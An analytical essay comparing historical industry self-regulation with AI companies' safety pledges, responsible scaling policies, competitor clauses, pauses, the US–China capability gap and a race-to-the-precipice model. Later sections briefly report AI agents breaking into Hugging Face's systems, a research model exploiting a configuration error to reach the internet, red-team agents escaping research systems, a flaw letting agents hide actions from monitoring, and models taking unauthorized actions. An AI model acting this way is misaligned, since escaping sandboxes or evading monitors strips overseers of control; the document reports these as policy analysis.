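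In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a union could break competition law by agreeing with some employers to impose a wage on others, but that firms may jointly lobby officials even if they intend to eliminate competitors. The Tennessee company eventually lost for lack of proof. In a separate suit by a Kentucky producer, a jury found that the union and Consolidation Coal had conspired against small operators, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1970.

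New York's dressmakers broke the law when they boycotted shops that sold copied designs. Under the court's view of lobbying, they could have asked Congress to ban the copies without that legal risk. Firms that cannot lawfully shut out their competitors therefore have a good reason to ask the government to do it.

### Telling the two motives apart

Opponents of early closing thought large shops were trying to raise their rivals' costs. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Shops Early Closing Bill*, the Earl of Wemyss said that big stores such as Marshall's and Maple's would get two-thirds of a district to vote for closing at seven. The big stores' customers would be at dinner by then, he said, while working people would just be setting out to shop.

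His suspicion was reasonable, but it doesn't fit the case of Maple's. The firm's owner, John Blundell Maple MP, led the opposition to Lubbock's 1888 bill, even though it would have restricted smaller shops that stayed open later. His own firm would not have had to change its hours, because it already closed at seven on weekdays and two on Saturdays.

Motives are hard to observe, and a firm can want both to solve a common problem and to weaken a competitor. AI companies that call for legislation face the same suspicion. Several things that outsiders can check make one motive more likely than the other:

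- Who supports the law. Support means more if it comes from the firms that would have to change most. The Early Closing Association asked 2,000 small shopkeepers in the poorest and latest-closing parts of London, and a substantial majority wanted the bill. More than 290 tradesmen's associations later supported a closing law and only two opposed it.
- What the rule costs each kind of firm per sale. If small firms or firms in one region pay much more, the others may be trying to hurt them. An 80-hour limit on machines hardly affected a New England mill that ran for 48 hours, but it was a severe cut for a southern mill that ran for 110.
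- Whether firms tried to agree first, and why they failed. The drapers closed their shops and reopened only after a newcomer stayed open. Firms that have never followed the rule themselves have given less proof that they want it.
- Whether they would accept another rule that solves the same problem. If cotton manufacturers had cared only about women working at night, they could have been satisfied with mills that ran at night with men. The institute went on to seek a limit on machine hours, which suggests that output was at least as important to it.
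- Whether the law includes help for firms that would struggle to comply, such as a later starting date or a shared service. A large firm that opposes such help, when it would not weaken the protection, is probably trying to keep its competitors' costs high.
- What people outside the industry think. Trades councils, which represented organised workers, supported early closing even though their members shopped in the evening. But the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned in a debate recorded in Hansard (1901) that Parliament would easily hear from philanthropists and find it very difficult to hear from ordinary customers.

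By these tests, the shopkeepers have the strongest case. Their agreements had failed in practice, and many of the people who wanted the law kept the kind of small shop that Wemyss was trying to protect. The potters are harder to judge because they never tried an agreement and their smaller competitors probably had more to lose. The cotton manufacturers had a real collective-action problem, since no mill could afford to be the only one to stop running at night. But their solution was also meant to raise prices and would have shifted business from the South to the North, so their humanitarian argument should not have been taken at face value.

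## AI safety commitments and their competitor clauses

The Cotton-Textile Institute wanted 75 per cent of its industry to agree before it started its plan to end night work for women. Several AI companies have put a similar condition into their safety policies. These competitor clauses make a company's safeguards, or its willingness to pause, depend on what its rivals do. AI companies' joint promises since 2023 don't contain such clauses, but most are vague and none has a penalty for breaking it.

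### Four joint pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reports that eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, made matching promises that September. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test products before release, guard against cyberattacks and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. Some of the testing was supposed to involve independent experts, but O'Brien and Miller reported that the pledges didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

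At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents went further. Each promised to publish thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later. The promise has no exception for competition, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it could technically comply by counting a risk as intolerable only if rivals' models don't already pose it.

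DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they signed a set that China's AI Industry Alliance, a national trade body, published in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams, protect data and be more open about their systems. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to hold a model back.

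On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. In a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies commit to these controls whether or not a law ever requires them.

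| Pledge | Signatories | Some companies outside it | Most demanding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15, later 16 | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Test products before release, partly with independent experts |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold |
| China, December 2024 | 17 | All American developers | Test models for dangerous behaviour |
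| White House, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, all Chinese developers | Submit safeguards to an independent auditor or evaluator |

Most of the best-known AI developers have signed a safety commitment, but they haven't all signed the same one. American brewers, distillers and winemakers were in a similar position in the 1990s, when each trade had its own advertising code and the distillers' code was by far the strictest.

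### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) tested compliance with the first of these pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics. They scored the sixteen companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score in that category was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

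A company may score low because it did little or because it disclosed little. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the zeros probably make their protection of model weights look worse than it is. The study also had no comparison group, so the scores can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Research on Responsible Care could compare members' plants with plants outside the programme, but there are too few AI developers to do this well. The scores do show that the public couldn't confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

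The Seoul pledge set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. That March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger safety rules, graded seven developers more broadly that summer. Anthropic did best, with a C+. Zhipu, a Chinese company that had signed the pledge, and DeepSeek, which had not, both failed. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish.

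Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it faced no formal sanction. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive advertising, but would have to prove what the company had promised, which is difficult when the wording is loose.

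### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies' own policies are more specific than the joint pledges. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy matched levels of capability to levels of protection. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the protections weren't ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

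A pause could be very expensive if rivals kept going. Anthropic hoped to reduce this problem by persuading them to adopt similar rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way to do this. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a kind of club benefit, since scarce engineers may prefer a careful company, and a firm that wants to hire them has to become more careful too.

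Some evidence suggests the approach worked. In its explanation of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy had also pushed Anthropic's staff to build filters that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The company introduced these and other protections in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google might have written frameworks anyway, because governments were asking for them, but the timing fits Anthropic's account.

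Anthropic also loosened the policy in small ways before it mentioned competition as a reason. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it activated the stronger protections, it dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do so and that theft wasn't the main danger at that level. These changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing rules that it had to follow itself.

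### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so the world might end up less safe.

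Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It was acting on what it expected competition to do, like the Staffordshire potters, who asked for a law without first trying an agreement. Its argument differs from the distillers' complaint about lost sales, because Anthropic says pausing while others continue could defeat the purpose of the pause. This is plausible if another developer would soon release an equally dangerous model, but much less convincing if the company that pauses is well ahead, since nobody else could then do the same damage for some time.

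There were reasons besides competition. Anthropic's tests had become hard to interpret. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high either. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. A single company probably couldn't provide some of the protections that the old policy would eventually have required. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

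Anthropic divided its old commitments into plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. It also began to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to reach, but it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

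The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a well-funded state couldn't steal it and that even the chief executive couldn't misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its safeguards more thoroughly.

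Under the recommendations, a developer that stays outside the safety rules avoids the cost of following them and also raises that cost for members. Each developer's security has to be strong enough to stop the most capable attacker that isn't bound by credible safety rules. If all the serious developers accepted the rules, they would no longer need to treat each other as threats, and each could spend less on protecting its model weights.

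### Three scenarios and the one left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last row below is a case the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
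|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
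| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | None |

The last row shows the situation an outsider creates. If four competitors are careful and a fifth is not, the second commitment doesn't apply, because it requires evidence about all of them. The first doesn't apply either if the fifth is close behind. Poor information has a similar effect, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are safe, and it expects that it often won't know enough to be sure.

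Delaying also uses up the lead that makes the first commitment apply. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its rivals keep working at the same speed, the commitment can delay it by about four months at most. That may be enough to finish some tests, but not to solve a hard research problem.

The appendix sets a minimum. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Knowing that a company is free to pause does not help a rival predict whether it will.

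These commitments may soon matter in practice. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or is expected to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this. So it isn't clear that Anthropic yet has a model it would call highly capable.

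Even experts with unusual access found it hard to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had by mid-July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold on 8 July. It also withheld some of its forecasts from the public, partly because they might help other developers, so competition can make a safety rule harder to check as well as harder to follow.

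Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November. Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote

Other developers had added clauses about rivals to their policies a year earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, so the 2025 clause is better evidence of how it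 reasoned then than of what it would do now.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's protections might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It gave no list of conditions like OpenAI's, so it is harder to predict what would lead the company to relax its protections.

Meta's framework, published the same month, had a similar effect but worked differently. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list if it could not reduce the risk. A model doesn't uniquely enable something that people can already do with another developer's model. Meta could therefore go ahead with a system because a rival had released a similar one, without changing its rule or announcing that it had relaxed it. This matters more for Meta than for most of its rivals because Meta had released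 many open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

### How small relaxations add up

All these clauses involve marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Measuring this is sensible for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, another model that does the same probably adds little harm. GovAI has analysed company policies that judge risk this way, and one of its concerns is that many small increases, each defensible when a company makes it, can add up to a large one.

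Suppose two developers each have a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster. Each allows its next model to be 10 per cent riskier than its rival's latest, reasoning that such a small difference hardly matters. The first developer releases a model with a risk of 0.11 per cent, the second replies with one at 0.121 per cent, and they keep taking turns.

| Releases since the start | Risk of the latest model |
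|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 0.21% |
| 16 | 0.46% |
| 24 | 0.98% |

After twelve releases each, the risk has grown almost tenfold, though neither developer ever exceeded its rival's risk level by more than 10 per cent. This happens because the baseline rises each time a developer relaxes its standard. If both had kept comparing their models with the first one, the limit would have stayed at 0.11 per cent.

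OpenAI's fourth condition would prevent this sequence if both developers followed it, because neither could be riskier than the other. But if a third developer with no rule at all released a model with a risk of 1 per cent, the other two could relax to just below 1 per cent and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's third condition, about overall risk, might stop them, but a company that wants to launch a product has an incentive to conclude that it adds little to that risk.

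Anthropic handles marginal risk mainly through disclosure. If it decides that the industry's risk is high and that it should go ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what good it expects to do by continuing, and how it has tried to warn the public and persuade governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These steps would make a gradual increase in risk easier to notice, but they do not limit it.

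### Why rely on the next promise?

Critics of the February rewrite worried more about its effect on trust than about any one safeguard. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the old rule. But he argued that people had relied on its promises, and that abandoning them would make future coordination harder between companies and with governments. In a follow-up post, Zvi described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

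Dropping a promise could make a rival less willing to cooperate later. Suppose a second developer would gain 2 from a pause that Anthropic joins, because both have time to make their models safer, and would lose 3 if it paused and Anthropic didn't. It should pause only if it thinks Anthropic is at least 60 per cent likely to keep its word. If a promise Anthropic dropped earlier lowers the rival's estimate from 70 to 50 per cent, the rival won't pause, even if Anthropic is sincere this time.

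*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a member of Anthropic's staff, argues that the old promise was never that firm. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The author accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

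This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't answer the concern about reliability. If the 2023 promise always had an exit, rivals and governments should have trusted it less from the start, and they should assume later promises have exits too. The critics' prediction is also hard to test. No rival is known to have refused to cooperate because of the rewrite, and others had written competitor clauses before Anthropic did, so they didn't need its example.

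A company's past actions can also be evidence of what it will do. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the rewrite among several reasons to doubt the company. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agreed that the costs were substantial. Anthropic's willingness to sometimes give up revenue for its principles should somewhat raise a rival's estimate of how likely it is to keep a promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will give up revenue when a promise requires it and a competitor is about to overtake it.

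### A pause if others pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. If this continued, AI might eventually design its own successors without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This could make the systems much harder to control.

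The company thought the world should have the option of slowing AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted by Lawfare. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares this to an extremely complex form of arms control.

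The reasoning is the same as in Mill's example of the nine-hour day. A company that publicly says it would join a general slowdown gives its rivals useful information, because some may be holding back from a slowdown only for fear of being alone.

But the statement is far from an agreement. Anthropic said what it expected to do without promising to do it. It didn't name the developers who would have to stop and, unlike the conditional promises that can start a club, it didn't say how many would be enough. If developers say only that they would slow down when others do, each may wait for the rest.

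The condition is also difficult to meet. If it covers five rivals, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about a third of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", which is too confident, since rivals' decisions are not independent and one company's agreement might persuade others. But the more developers the condition covers, the less Anthropic gives up by making the offer. Even willing companies would have to arrange a joint slowdown carefully, because competition law restricts agreements to limit output.

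Anthropic's position changed again that autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November he still considered a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also admitted a tension in his company's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. The same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was a smaller step than a complete stop, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on what its rivals did.

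## How much of an AI safety agreement outsiders could undo

Anthropic could pause its releases without waiting for its rivals, but it couldn't stop customers from switching to them. An outsider can weaken a safety agreement by selling the signatories' customers a product developed with fewer precautions, or by building the dangerous system that the signatories have put off. How soon an outsider could build that system depends on how far behind it is and how much of its progress comes from the companies that are slowing down.

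Most of the evidence compares American developers with Chinese ones. That isn't quite the same as comparing members with outsiders, because the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) signed the Seoul pledge.

### What outsiders could sell

If signatories raised prices to pay for safeguards, or held back their best models, Chinese developers could take some of their business immediately. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But they would struggle to serve everyone. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

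Open-weight models partly remove this limit, because customers can run them on suitable chips they own or rent. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A chip shortage therefore slows Chinese developers' training of new models more than it restricts the use of their existing ones.

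### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Other comparisons give similar figures. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the company considered comparable to the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind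 in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Asia Society estimates a shorter gap of two to three months. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

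All these figures measure past gaps, so a Chinese model matching an American one from seven months ago doesn't mean China will need seven months to match today's best. Release dates can also understate the American lead, because American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them. For this reason, a December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to that lead.

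### Learning from the leaders

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Much of this learning happens through distillation, training one model on another's answers. American developers spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of this computation by collecting the solutions. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

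Chinese companies do this on a very large scale. Anthropic has accused Alibaba alone of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Followers can also buy training data for less a few months after the leaders, read about methods that worked, or steal secrets.

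The 13-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese developers, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. It then used the past relationship between computing power and capability to convert this advantage into a lead of about 13 months. It used experiments such as DeepSeek's to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

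These figures also give a rough idea of how much a slowdown would shrink the lead. A sixteenfold advantage in chips is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. Distillation, at 6.5 months, is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. The table shows the eventual lead if American developers gave up some of their computing power, under two assumptions about distillation.

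| American advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation is always worth four times the chips | Lead if distillation always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible for large cuts, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. On that assumption, American developers could give up half their computing power and keep about three-quarters of their lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

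The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. The past relationship between computing power and capability may not continue, especially if AI starts to do most of the research. IFP also had little evidence about distillation. The gap predicted from computing power is 13 months and the gap measured by benchmarks is about 6.5, but factors other than distillation that help Chinese developers could account for some of the difference.

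One possibility is that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, since developers with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. Another possibility is that ideas spread without distillation. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

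Distillation may also matter less than the number of messages suggests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed what three Chinese developers had reportedly used Claude for and concluded that the effect was "very mixed". Most distillation just cleans up existing data, which many models can do.

ByteDance offers some evidence on the other side. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, but thought copying would never let it overtake the leaders. The company may have had another reason, since AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that it wanted to avoid angering the White House. Still, Zhang had little reason to exaggerate how much the decision was setting the company back.

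### Why a slowdown differs from an output cut

In the partial-cartel model, outsiders' costs don't depend on what members do. If the members of an AI safety agreement slow down, outsiders gain customers, as they do in the cartel model, but they may also find it harder to improve their products because they have fewer new models to learn from.

Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and American developers work at half speed for a year. The Americans then make as much progress as they used to make in six months. If Chinese progress is independent of American work, the Chinese developers make 12 months' progress, and the gap shrinks to one month. If half of their progress comes from the Americans and that half also slows to half speed, they make nine months' progress and remain four months behind. If all of their progress comes from the Americans, the gap stays at seven months.

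A short pause would probably slow followers less than this, because they could keep learning from models the leaders had already released. Followers' dependence on leaders matters more in a long slowdown, after followers have learned most of what they can from those models.

The type of restraint matters too. If American companies keep developing models but wait six months longer before releasing them, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to copy. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the American companies' real lead and might widen it. But those companies would still be building dangerous systems at the same speed.

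American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reported that its new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. Blocking distillation should widen the American lead and make a slowdown safer in the short run, but it may eventually make the slowdown less effective, because Chinese developers that have learned to manage without American models won't slow down when American companies do.

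A bigger lead may not settle the political argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes talking to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down. When asked how large it should be, none of them had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, a slowdown that depends on it will never start.

### What happened when developers held back

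In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The following month it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that cost was extra monitoring, which added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026). If a company monitored half of its computing this way, it would need about 10 per cent more computing power overall.

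In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, and some of the agents reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut the training systems off from the internet. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards.

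Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted more time for security and alignment, and had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

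Amodei called six weeks substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The delay may also have achieved little. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure, which came from his model, was slightly too low. He was more impressed by Anthropic's second promise, to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. He expected this to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period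 when AI takes over that research. Lifland favours a much longer slowdown and his estimates are very uncertain, but Anthropic's other research continued while the training run waited, so the delay would have set the company back by less than six weeks.

Rivals kept releasing models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but no Chinese developer took the lead. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. This is little evidence of what a long pause would do, because a rival can't train a much better model in 11 days, and a training run that started in late November wouldn't have produced a product for some time.

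People outside these companies also have trouble checking what a pause involves. The public can't tell whether Anthropic would have started training in November. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 1 September it disclosed that, after incidents involving its own models, it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A rival that wanted to slow down only if Anthropic did would have had trouble finding out in time that Anthropic had stopped some training.

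Independent evaluators can help. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An evaluator with access to a company's training schedule could more easily check whether the company had delayed training than whether the delay had made the next model safer.

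### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition affects safety when the first team to build a very powerful AI takes the whole prize. Teams differ in capability, and each decides how much effort to put into precautions, which slow it down. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing. Each team also places some value on a rival winning safely, but less if the enmity between them is greater.

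Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Twelve months of precautions would remove all risk, and six months would remove half of it. A follower that is three months behind can win only by spending over three months less on precautions than the leader. If the leader spends six months, the follower can overtake by spending just under three, which gives it almost a 25 per cent chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win gives a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth half as much, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader spent any longer, the follower would overtake, so in this example the leader can spend up to twice its lead on precautions.

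The same assumptions show what happens if the leader promises to take full precautions and the follower promises nothing.

| Leader's head start | Risk of disaster if both race | Risk if only the leader promises full precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 67% | 17% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 4 months | 33% | 33% |
| 5 months | 17% | 42% |
| 6 months or more | 0% | 0% |

The follower overtakes a leader that keeps its promise if the leader's head start is less than six months. The promise still makes a disaster less likely when the two teams are very close, because the follower can win while taking most of the precautions. But if the head start is five months, the follower has to skip five months of precautions to win, while a leader that had made no promise would have skipped only two. A six-month head start removes the danger only because of the figures invented for this example. If full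 precautions took three years, the leader would need a head start of 18 months.

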